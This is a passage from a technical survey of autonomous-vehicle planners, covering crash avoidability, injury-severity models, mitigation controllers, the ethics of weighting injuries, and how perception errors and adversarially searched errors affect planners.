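| A planner that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s | 13.3 m | 36.2 m |
| UN Model 2 | at least 18.1 m | at least 45.9 m |
| UN Model 1 | 21.0 m | 48.1 m |

If the other car keeps its speed, the 15 m gap is enough to avoid a crash under the braking rule, and the crash would also be avoidable in a replay if one of the planner's settings made it react within half a second. The crash is unpreventable under both UN models, so a tester using them would excuse the planner, while one using the braking rule would count the crash against it.

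If the other car brakes to a stop, the ego vehicle cannot avoid it by braking alone, but it can by steering. Without braking, it would reach the other car after 1.1 seconds. To clear a car 1.9 m wide, it has to move 1.9 m sideways in that time, which takes a sideways acceleration of about 3.2 m/s². Tyres on a dry road can easily provide that. A search for an evasive trajectory would therefore class the crash as avoidable if a neighbouring lane was free, and probably as unavoidable if other cars occupied both neighbouring lanes.

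The planner has to choose before it is clear whether the other car will keep moving or stop. If it predicts that the other car will keep moving, it brakes in its lane. If the other car then stops, the planner's car hits it at about 7 m/s, even when braking at 8 m/s² from the first instant. If the planner predicts that the other car will stop, it swerves at once, perhaps needlessly, into a lane where another vehicle may be coming up from behind.

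## Reducing the harm of a crash that cannot be avoided

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that even a car with complete knowledge of its surroundings and almost instant reactions cannot avoid every crash. The planner can still influence what the car hits, how fast, and with which part of its body. To choose between crashes, the planner has to estimate how badly each would injure people.

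### Delta-v

Most estimates start from delta-v, the change of velocity that a vehicle undergoes in a crash. Suppose vehicle 1 hits vehicle 2, and the two crumple together and move off at a common velocity **v**′. With masses *m* and velocities **v**, conservation of momentum gives

*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ = (*m*₁ + *m*₂)**v**′.

Solving for **v**′ and subtracting **v**₁ gives the change of velocity of vehicle 1:

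**v**′ − **v**₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × (**v**₂ − **v**₁).

The size of that change depends on the closing speed, which follows from the two speeds and the angle *α* between the directions of travel:

Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos *α*).

The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses this formula. The lighter party always has the larger delta-v. If two 1,500 kg cars collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each has a delta-v of 5 m/s. If one of them instead hits a 15-tonne truck at the same closing speed, the car's delta-v is 9.1 m/s and the truck's is 0.9 m/s. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's delta-v is 9.5 m/s and the car's is 0.5 m/s.

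### Injury risk functions

An injury risk function converts delta-v into the probability of an injury of a given severity. Geisslinger and colleagues use a logistic curve:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ)).

*H* is the probability that a person's worst injury is at least "serious" (level 3) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, written MAIS3+. The researchers estimated the coefficients from a US government sample of crash reports, and *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

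The coefficients in the table are invented but plausible, with *c*₀ = 6, *c*₁ = 0.35 per m/s, and *c*ₐ = 1 for a side impact or 0 for a front or rear impact.

| Delta-v | Front or rear | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 10 m/s | 7.6% | 18% |
| 15 m/s | 32% | 56% |
| 20 m/s | 73% | 88% |

In a frontal crash, cutting delta-v (the vehicle's change in velocity during the impact) from 15 to 10 m/s prevents about four times as many serious injuries as cutting it from 10 to 5 m/s, because the curve of injury risk against delta-v is steepest in the middle.

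Side impacts are worse than frontal or rear ones because the front and rear of a car have long structures that absorb energy, while a door is close to the occupant. *SACA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the energy of a collision by 0.41 for a side impact, 0.35 for a frontal one and 0.21 for a rear one. Some planners therefore turn the car before an impact so that its front or rear takes the force.

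Pedestrians and cyclists have no vehicle structure to protect them, so Geisslinger and colleagues estimate a separate harm function for unprotected road users. Their greater vulnerability can justify hitting something else instead. In one case from *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024), the car swerves to avoid a scooter rider and risks side-swiping another vehicle.

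### Brake or steer?

A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a stopped car appears 22 m ahead. Another car is driving alongside in the next lane at the same speed. Each car weighs 1,500 kg and carries one person.

If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the stopped car at √(25² − 2 × 8 × 22) = 16.5 m/s, and each car has a delta-v of 8.3 m/s. If it steers instead, with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², it just clears the stopped car but side-swipes the neighbouring car. These two cars have the same forward speed, so the delta-v depends only on their sideways closing speed of 4.4 m/s, and is 2.2 m/s for each car. The coefficients above give the following probabilities of a serious injury.

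| Manoeuvre | Ego vehicle | Stopped car | Neighbour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0 | 8.5% |
| Steer | 1.4% | 0 | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Steering cuts the expected number of serious injuries by two-thirds, even though side impacts are more dangerous at a given delta-v. But the side-swipe pushes the neighbouring car sideways at 2.2 m/s, perhaps into the oncoming lane. If it hits a car coming the other way at 20 m/s, both cars have a delta-v of 22.5 m/s, and each driver has an 87% probability of serious injury. This second crash adds 1.73 expected serious injuries, so braking is better if the probability of the second crash is above about 3%. A planner that calculates only the harm from the first impact would always steer.

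### Crash severity in the controller's objective

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) added crash severity to the quantity that a model predictive controller minimises in every planning cycle. In outline, their objective is

cost = deviation from the commanded path and speed + potential field + crash severity index.

The controller uses a potential field, an artificial cost that rises as the car nears an obstacle. When it can't find a way to avoid a crash, it adds a crash severity index, which measures how bad the impact would be, to its objective. It also accounts for road rules and how the vehicle moves. In simulation, it avoided obstacles and reduced the severity of crashes it could not avoid.

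The University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* describes a system whose first rule is to avoid pedestrians. The system then takes into account relative speeds, collision angles, and differences in mass and vehicle type. A thesis from the same group, Rasekhipour's *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise ranks obstacles by how much harm hitting them would cause.

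Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, gives the example of hitting a passenger car instead of a large truck. With the formulas above and a closing speed of 10 m/s, hitting the truck gives the ego vehicle's occupant a 5.6% probability of serious injury and the truck driver 0.3%. Hitting the car gives the occupant of each vehicle a 1.4% probability. This halves the combined risk, but the other driver's risk is about four times as high as the truck driver's would have been.

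In *RCMS*, Tariq, Isele and colleagues (2023) make two criticisms of the Waterloo controller. It simplifies the vehicle's motion to a linear model to save computing time, so it may plan movements that the car cannot carry out in an emergency. It also has no rule for when to switch on, which limits its use as an add-on to another driving system.

*Integrated Crash Avoidance and Mitigation Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Qin, Hashemi and Khajepour, 2021) presents a controller that switches between following the path, avoiding a crash and mitigating one. The controller models the tyre forces that arise when a car brakes and steers at once. It measures severity as the probability of a serious injury, based on statistics from real crashes. In simulation, it reduced severity while keeping the vehicle stable. Tariq and colleagues object that it uses only time to collision to decide when to switch,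 and that its computing times are unknown.

In *Vehicle crash mitigation strategy in unavoidable collision scenarios*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead generate a set of sample paths, estimate the severity of the crash at the end of each, and choose the path with the least severe crash. Their severity index covers several patterns of impact between vehicles, and they approximate it with a neural network to save time. In simulated crashes at motorway entries, at junctions and on slopes, combining braking with steering reduced severity more than common avoidance strategies did.

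### RCMS

Tariq and colleagues' risk-aware crash mitigation system (RCMS) takes over from the normal planner in an emergency and hands control back afterwards. It uses two measures of danger because each misses some cases when used alone.

The first is the overlap between two bell-shaped clouds, one around the ego vehicle and one around the other vehicle. It catches tailgating. A car that follows very closely at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, yet it will crash if the leader brakes. The second measure is based on the time to closest encounter,

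*t* = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

where **p** is the other vehicle's position relative to the ego vehicle and **v** is its relative velocity. It catches dangers that are still some distance away, including sideways ones. For example, if another car is 10 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, and is closing by 5 m/s lengthwise and 2 m/s sideways, the closest encounter comes after 2.0 seconds. The centres of the two cars would then be half a metre apart, which means a collision.

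RCMS switches on when either measure passes a high threshold, and switches off only when both have fallen below lower ones. If the on and off thresholds were the same, control could switch back and forth between two systems with different goals.

Once active, RCMS plans 3 seconds ahead in 30 steps and minimises

*J* = sum over the steps of (situational risk + a small penalty on steering and acceleration).

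The situational risk adds up a contribution from each nearby vehicle and one from the edges of the road. A vehicle's contribution is

*η* / (*α* + *d*²) × (a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on its direction of motion),

where *d* is the distance to the vehicle, scaled for its size and orientation, and *η* and *α* are constants. RCMS also allows up to twice the speed limit, since accelerating is sometimes the only escape. Solving the problem took 0.06 seconds on average and 0.08 at worst.

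Tariq and colleagues tested three motorway situations in simulation:

- An object approaches from the side at the end of the road. The car swerves right to pass in front of it, two vehicles ahead then stop abruptly, and the car swerves into the left-most lane.
- A fast vehicle closes in from behind while the car is travelling at 4 m/s. The car accelerates to 7 m/s, swerves left and narrowly escapes, using the hard shoulder to recover.
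- A car in the next lane cuts in while another vehicle tailgates. Emergency braking and carrying on would both cause a crash, and RCMS steers left onto the shoulder.

All three ended without a collision. This is evidence that RCMS avoids difficult crashes, but it does not test whether RCMS makes an unavoidable crash less harmful. The RCMS objective contains no delta-v or injury probability, so it does not directly distinguish a mild impact from a severe one.

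### A map of injury probability

*Minimal Injury Risk Motion Planning using Active Mitigation* (Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that uses a map of the area around the car showing the estimated probability of injury to all road users, including those outside the car. When a collision is inevitable, the planner selects the target with the lowest total risk.

To find a path, it uses a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. The method draws many random sequences of steering and acceleration, simulates each one and adds up its cost *S*. The new plan is an average of the sequences, each weighted by

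*w* = exp(−*S*/*λ*) / (sum of exp(−*S*/*λ*) over all sequences).

With *λ* = 1, three sequences with costs of 1, 2 and 5 get weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. The method does not need a smooth or linear cost, so it suits a risk map that changes abruptly at the edge of a vehicle. But if half of the good sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can run straight into it. Choosing one target first probably reduces this problem.

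Guardini and colleagues ran the planner in real time on a real vehicle, mixing simulated obstacles into the vehicle's sensor data. The planner found collision-free paths in complex situations and picked the target with the lowest total injury risk when a collision was inevitable.

### Expected severity under uncertainty

The worked example assumed exact positions and speeds. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, calculate severity when the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are uncertain. They define risk as

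*R* = ∫ *s*(*θ*, *v*ₑ, *v*ₒ) *p*(*x*, *y*, *θ*, *v*ₒ) d*x* d*y* d*θ* d*v*ₒ,

where *x* and *y* give the other vehicle's position, *θ* is its heading relative to the ego vehicle, *v*ₑ and *v*ₒ are the two speeds, *p* is the probability density and *s* is the severity. The integral covers every combination in which the vehicles overlap, so it is the average severity over all the possibilities, with a miss counting as zero.

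To compute it quickly, the researchers cover each vehicle with three overlapping circles for its front, middle and rear. Every pair of circles, such as the front of one car and the middle of the other, has its own severity function. Where several pairs touch, the method averages their severities. The function is

*s* = *w* × *m*ₑ*m*ₒ / (2(*m*ₑ + *m*ₒ)) × *V*,

where the weight *w* is 20 for front against middle, 5 for front against front and 1 for the rest. *V* is *v*ₑ² + *v*ₒ² for a head-on crash, the square of the striking car's speed for a side impact, and the difference of the squares for a rear-end crash.

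This is close to the energy that deforms two vehicles when they stick together, but that energy depends on the square of the closing speed. If the vehicles travel at 15 and 5 m/s, the closing speed is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so its square is four times as large in the head-on crash. The method's values of *V* are 250 and 200, a ratio of 1.25. Leaving aside the weights, the method therefore understates the severity of head-on crashes relative to rear-end ones.

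Tolksdorf and colleagues tested five cases in which both vehicles keep a constant speed and pass through each other. With the vehicles at 15 and 5 m/s, the risk at the moment of contact was 2.0 × 10⁵ for a head-on crash and 1.5 × 10⁵ for a rear-end one. These values are close partly because of the formula, and probably also because the researchers gave the other car's heading a standard deviation of 1.5 radians, or 86°. With so much uncertainty about its direction, the two crashes are nearly indistinguishable in the calculation.

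In the other three cases, a car struck the side of a stationary ego vehicle at 50 km/h. The highest risk was 1.21 × 10⁵ for an impact on the door, 1.07 × 10⁵ near the front and 0.69 × 10⁵ near the rear.

On a laptop, one estimate took 0.43 milliseconds, about 0.01 milliseconds longer than estimating only the probability of a collision. A planner could therefore score about 100 positions in 43 milliseconds. The method needs 6.5 seconds of preparation, and the researchers have not yet used it inside a planner.

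### How often there is a choice

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a truck blocking a T-junction on a dry road. The simulations covered 1,165 combinations of the car's speed (30 to 72 km/h) and the time to collision (0.25 to 2.95 seconds).

Steering manoeuvres avoided the crash in 81% of the combinations, compared with 45% for braking alone. They also cut the average impact speed from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. The researchers classed the crash as unavoidable but still open to mitigation in only 1.9% of the combinations. Nearly all the other crashes were either avoidable or, by their criterion, impossible to mitigate.

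At this junction, a planner gained far more from better avoidance than from choosing between crashes. The researchers attribute this to the junction's shape, because a car with enough room to stop usually also had enough room to steer around the truck. On a busy motorway with vehicles on both sides, the planner could have a choice in a much larger share of crashes.

### Do crash statistics fit these crashes?

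Severity models are based on crashes that human drivers had, but a planner may steer into impacts that are rare in those records. The formula for delta-v also assumes that the vehicles stick together, which they don't do in a glancing impact. If a car scrapes along a stopped car of the same weight at 25 m/s while closing sideways at only 2 m/s, the formula gives a delta-v of 12.5 m/s, but the true figure is nearer 1 m/s, plus a little for friction. A planner using the formula could choose the frontal crash in the example above, with its delta-v of 8.3 m/s, over the milder scrape.

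Crash records can also bias a planner's choice of what to hit. Geisslinger and colleagues found that their data would disadvantage front-seat passengers by making the planner too likely to hit the passenger side of a car. This is probably because the passenger seat is often empty, so impacts on that side injure fewer people in the records. They corrected for the bias by treating the left and right sides of a car alike.

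Such models can still be useful because a planner only needs to rank the available crashes by severity, and even a crude model ranks them correctly when their speeds differ greatly. The models are weaker when crashes are similar in severity, because the ranking then depends on which part of the vehicle is hit and at what angle. Tolksdorf and colleagues' method uses a separate function for each pair of vehicle parts, so it could incorporate better data, but the researchers set the current weights by hand.

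### A wrong verdict of "unavoidable"

A planner that switches to mitigation too early can miss a chance to avoid the crash or cause a new one. Arab and colleagues list needless evasive manoeuvres among the hazards of their system, because these can lead to a rear-end collision or a loss of control.

Suppose the stopped car in the worked example might be a false detection. Steering causes the side-swipe whether or not the stopped car is real, while braking does little harm if the road is clear and nobody is following closely. Steering reduces the expected number of serious injuries only if the probability that the stopped car is real exceeds 33%. A 2% chance that the side-swipe leads to the head-on crash raises that threshold to 74%.

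Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that lower harm in real emergencies can come with more false alarms. Their system has a language model choose between braking, steering, drifting and doing nothing. They measured its collision loss, which combines the energy of the impact with the part of the car that takes it. They also tested the system in false emergencies, with a penalty of 0.5 for needless braking or steering and 1 for needless drifting. The table gives the averages for a junction with a truck approaching from the side.

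| Version | Collision loss | False-alarm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Without risk estimates and predicted intentions | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Without specialised training | 1.85 | 0.27 |
| Imitation learning | 2.36 | 0.35 |

Without the risk estimates and predicted intentions, the system did nearly as well in real emergencies but had the highest false-alarm penalty. A test containing only unavoidable crashes would have shown almost none of this difference.

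Tariq and colleagues predict that other vehicles will keep their current acceleration, which reduces the risk of misjudging whether a crash can be avoided. A planner that assumes other drivers are hostile may concentrate on softening a crash it could have avoided, while one that assumes they will cooperate may attempt an escape that fails and makes the crash worse.

A planner can also minimise expected severity without first deciding whether a crash is unavoidable. It can compare all its trajectories on the same scale, whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 100%, and it moves gradually from avoidance to mitigation as fewer escape routes remain. It still depends on accurate probabilities, which a false detection would distort.

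### Whose injuries count

The Waterloo team, led by Khajepour, did not try to settle whether a car should put its occupants first or weigh everyone's well-being equally. Khajepour told Inside Unmanned Systems that car companies should have to follow rules or standards, with "a universal approach". The Waterloo system can incorporate such rules once carmakers and regulators agree on them.

Any severity index depends on a choice about how to weigh different people's injuries. Adding up the injuries in both vehicles gives everyone equal weight, counting only the ego vehicle's occupants puts them first, and a rule that prioritizes avoiding pedestrians puts pedestrians first. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study in which passengers had an incentive to choose cars that protect them no matter the harm to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars.

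Geisslinger and colleagues make the weighting explicit. Their planner calculates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times the harm *H*, and takes the highest value along the trajectory. The cost of a trajectory is

*J* = *w*_B(*J*_B − *J*_R) + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M,

where the *w* are adjustable weights. The terms stand for four principles:

- *J*_B is the average risk over all road users.
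- *J*_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- *J*_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. The researchers raise it to a power of at least 1, which shrinks it.
- *J*_R is a discount for road users who bear responsibility for the danger.

A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner picks a trajectory whose risk exceeds that limit only if it has no other option, and then it minimises *J* without considering comfort or progress.

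Applying the first three terms to the worked example, with a 2% chance of the head-on crash after the side-swipe, gives the following values.

| Term | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk over four people | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Average difference in risk | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.04 | 0.87 |

The first two terms favour steering and the third strongly favours braking, so the choice depends on their weights, which the principles do not determine. Geisslinger and colleagues leave room to adapt their framework to different cultures or even individuals, but say that how far to adapt it needs further research.

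The discount for responsibility is also open to dispute. The planner calculates the area where each road user could legally and physically be. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner can treat the road user as responsible and give their risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this discourages people from deliberately stepping in front of automated cars. They never discount a person's risk completely, and they leave the size of the discount to later work. Since their harm model deliberately ignores age, the risk to a child who runs into the road could be discounted as much as the risk to an adult who does so knowingly.

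In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set out rules for unavoidable accidents. The rules prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, as well as offsetting victims against one another. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, and people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Geisslinger and colleagues meet the first rule by leaving out personal features, and they cite the German code's call for "balancing risks" in support of their approach. Summing injuries is harder to reconcile with the ban on offsetting. In the worked example, steering lowers the total by moving danger from the stopped car's occupant to a neighbour who was not at risk. Supporters of risk-based planning reply that the planner assigns small probabilities to people and does not select a victim, as is already the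 case with speed limits. That reply is convincing for ordinary driving, but less so in the last half-second before a certain crash, when the probabilities may be close to 0 or 1.

A different approach ranks rules by importance instead of adding weighted penalties, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for breaking a higher one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) tried this with an unavoidable collision in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s. Ranking needs no exact weights, but someone still has to decide whose safety comes first.

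### Tests on real vehicles

Three of these systems have run on real cars, but in all three the dangerous obstacles were at least partly simulated. Guardini and colleagues added simulated obstacles to real sensor data. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested their junction crash scenario using a real car and a digital twin, a virtual copy of the situation that runs alongside the real one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues drove a full-size electric car at 10 to 15 m/s towards a junction where a virtual truck approached from the left and a pedestrian was crossing. Braking alone would not have prevented the crash, and the car could not steer left because of the pedestrian. The car drifted to the right so that the truck would strike its rear instead of its doors. There was no real impact, so the collision loss was calculated.

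The language model had 4.2 seconds to answer but took an average of 5.7 seconds at the junction and 5.3 seconds in a second scenario on a one-way road. The system would therefore usually have fallen back on a simpler emergency manoeuvre unless it had a stored answer for a similar scene. The researchers analysed only the runs in which the model answered in time.

RCMS, the Waterloo controller, its successor by Qin and colleagues, the T-junction manoeuvres and Geisslinger and colleagues' planner all ran only in simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues analysed their planner in 2,000 scenarios. Several of these studies use the same estimate of harm to guide the planner and to judge the result, so an error in the injury model would not worsen the score.

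## What planners do when the object list is wrong

A false detection can make a planner swerve into a real car to avoid one that does not exist. Most planners in the tests described so far received a correct object list from the simulator. On the road, perception software gets some of the list wrong, sometimes because of fog, glare or a dirty lens. To study the planner alone, researchers usually skip the sensor data and add errors to the list directly.

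### Kinds of error

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) sorts perception errors into missed objects, ghost objects (detections of something that is not there), wrong types and wrong measurements. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) adds errors that develop over time, such as losing track of an object or changing its type from one frame to the next.

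| Error | Example | Likely effect on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A stopped car is not on the list | Drives on until the car appears |
| Ghost object | The list has a pedestrian on an empty road | Brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Wrong position | A parked bus appears a metre too far into the lane | Stops for a bus it could pass |
| Wrong size | A lorry appears as short as a car | Merges into space the lorry fills |
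| Wrong speed | A walking pedestrian appears to stand still | Drives on into the pedestrian's path |
| Wrong type | A cyclist appears as a pedestrian | Predicts too slow a movement |
| Flickering identity | A cyclist counts as a new object in every frame | Has no past positions to estimate speed from |

The stopping example from the start shows how a late detection can cause a collision. That car, travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², needs 26.25 m to stop, so with an obstacle 35 m ahead it has 8.75 m to spare. If the detector misses the obstacle for the first 0.7 seconds, the car covers another 10.5 m before it starts to respond, which leaves it 1.75 m short. It hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 1.75) = 4.6 m/s.

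The same delay does no harm if the obstacle is 60 m away, because the car still stops with 23 m to spare. Standard detection scores count both misses alike.

### Gaps in detection and lost identities

The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the share of frames with a miss. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and finds a car in 90% of them. If the misses are independent, only about one gap in a million lasts 0.7 seconds or more, since six more misses have to follow the first. Suppose instead that the chance of a miss is 90% after a miss and 1 in 90 after a detection. The detector still finds the car in 90% of frames, but 53% of the gaps last at least 0.7 seconds.

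This second detector is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues used such chains to remove a vehicle from the object list of the driving system Apollo while Apollo followed that vehicle to a red light in a simulator. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect, and Apollo could avoid a crash even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

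Losing track of an object's identity causes a different problem, because the planner can lose the object's speed too. Suppose a pedestrian is 3 m from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, while the car is 30 m away at 15 m/s. Both will reach the same point in 2 seconds. A planner that has the pedestrian's correct speed brakes at once and stops the car 3.75 m short. A planner whose list shows the pedestrian standing still does not brake until the pedestrian steps into the car's path, which is too late to stop.

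In a second test, with a jaywalking pedestrian, Apollo received the pedestrian's correct position in every frame, but there was a set probability that the pedestrian would be labeled as a new object. As this probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake. In the car-following test, frequently losing track of the car ahead for short periods had been fairly harmless, probably because a vehicle straight ahead is in the way whatever its speed.

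The researchers modelled the pedestrian test on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her several seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not foresee that she would cross in front of the car. This helps to explain why the software reacted so late, but it was only part of the cause. The human safety operator was looking at a phone, and the board gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

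### Fitting an error model to a detector

In the 2020 tests, the researchers set the error rates by hand. A perception error model takes them from a real detector. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted theirs in 2023 as follows:

1. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes, which come with the true positions of the objects at half-second intervals.
2. They matched each detected object with a true one, at most 10 m away.
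3. They sorted the objects by distance (in rings of 10 m), direction (in sectors of 30°) and how much of the object was visible (in four levels).
4. For each group, they counted how often the software lost an object or found it again between one moment and the next, which gives the two probabilities of a Markov chain.
5. They fitted a bell curve to the errors in distance and direction.

Each group ends up with seven numbers. Some groups contain few objects, so the method pulls their numbers towards those of neighbouring groups.

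In every frame, the simulator passes the true object list to the finished model. The model randomly keeps or drops each object, with a probability that depends on whether the object was on the list in the previous frame, and shifts the positions of those it keeps. The planner then drives the simulated car using the altered list. This takes much less computation than generating artificial images and lidar scans and running the real detector on them.

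The researchers fitted three versions, one for the camera alone, one for the lidar alone and one for all sensors together, and ran each through three scenarios 500 times. The table shows the share of runs in which Apollo came within 1 m of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Sensors | Jaywalking pedestrian | Slow vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
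| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the jaywalker about as often as the others did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not recognise the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. In the 2020 tests, smaller random errors of up to 12% in distance and 1.5° in direction made no major difference with a jaywalker. With both hazards, the camera version came too close far less often than with the jaywalker alone, which the researchers attribute to Apollo driving more slowly when there are two potential obstacles.

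This error model produces no ghost objects and doesn't change objects' sizes, speeds or types. Its results also assume that Apollo drives the same way with the model as with the real detector. Checking that fully would take tests with a physical car, so researchers usually check only that the model's errors are similar in size and distribution to the detector's.

### From random noise to worst cases

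Random errors of a realistic size often do little harm. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the size, position and heading of the other road users in nuPlan, scaled to the difference between a detector running in the car and a slower, more accurate one. In reactive traffic, the score of UrbanDriver, the early imitation planner described above, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. A version trained on noisy lists lost less, falling from 0.60 to 0.59, but scored lower both with and without the noise. The test did not remove objects from the list or add false ones, so it covered only the mildest kinds of error.

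Random draws also tend to miss rare combinations of errors. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, first tuned their driving system until 100 random draws from an error model caused no collision in any of five CARLA scenarios. The crash probability could still have been up to about 3%. They then searched for the crashes that the random draws had missed.

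The search looks for the errors that score best on a standard detection measure and still cause a crash. It first deletes one vehicle at a time from the whole drive. If a deletion causes a collision, the search shortens the period of missing detections from both ends as far as it can while the collision still happens. It then restores deleted detections at random, with small errors in position and heading, and keeps a change only if the detection score improves and the car still crashes.

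The researchers attacked two planners, one that solves an optimisation problem and one that follows a lane with IDM. The main measure was the nuScenes detection score, which combines missed and ghost objects with errors such as position and heading. Most successful attacks scored higher than 99% of the real detector BEVFusion's results on nuScenes. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection among 390, with an average position error of 6 cm, was enough to cause a crash. Following a vehicle in the same lane was harder to attack, and the best-scoring attack there needed 148 missed detections among 475.

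The errors occurred mainly when the two vehicles were close. In some attacks, successive small position errors made the tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, drift off the vehicle's true path.

Each of these errors is ordinary, and the sequences were fairly likely under the error model. But small random changes to an attack usually removed the crash, so the dangerous patterns occupy only small regions among all possible errors. Calculating how often they occur on the road would require adding up the probability of every pattern that causes a crash, which Sadeghi and colleagues note is infeasible in practice. The attacks left out ghost objects and gave the tracker the other vehicles' true speeds.

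Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, searched a richer error model, a neural network that processes all objects and the map together. It can therefore reproduce errors that a model of single objects cannot, such as when a camera-based detector reports the same car twice at different distances along the line of sight, as often happens. The network also has 128 spare slots for ghost objects. A short list of hidden numbers determines each object's errors. The network imitated three camera-based detectors more closely than simpler error models did, with a gap in precision 15 to 32% smaller than the best alternative's.

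The search starts from the most probable errors and adjusts the hidden numbers in up to 100 steps, each bringing the planned path closer to another road user. Every number must stay within one, two or three standard deviations of its expected value. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned path hits something.

| Detector | Real detections | Most probable modelled errors | Search within 1 SD | Within 2 SD | Within 3 SD |
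|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The largest relative increase, 85%, came with BEVFormer's errors, from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes. The errors that caused collisions were no larger than those the real DETR3D makes on the same recordings. These errors mainly affected the car's speed, for example by making it accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner is biased towards driving straight ahead, which is common in its training data.

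The planner was a simple imitation planner built for the study, and the open-loop test scored only one 3-second plan. Even the widest search found no collision in about 94% of scenes, though it could have missed some collisions.

### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Since an error of a given size can be harmless or fatal, some researchers score detectors by what their errors do to a plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be at each moment of the next 4 seconds, as probabilities over a grid of 0.3 m squares. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities,

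PKL = sum over future moments and squares *x* of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

A perfect detector scores 0. As a simplified example, suppose the network assigns probabilities only to driving on and stopping, and that these are 90% and 10% given the true objects. A ghost car straight ahead changes the probabilities to 20% and 80%, so the score is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. A ghost car in a parking space changes them only to 88% and 12%, so the score is 0.002.

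PKL rose when the researchers removed vehicles that were close or moving fast, while the nuScenes detection score stayed about the same wherever the missing vehicles were. For 75 scenes on which the two measures disagreed, the researchers asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL, although some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

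PKL measures how much the plan changes, and a large change can be harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) compares a ghost traffic cone that makes the car take a long detour with an error that shifts the path only slightly but makes the car hit a real cone. PKL would score the detour as the worse error. It would also give no penalty for two ghost cones that leave just enough room for the car to pass between them, because the car keeps its path even though the planner came closer to rejecting it.

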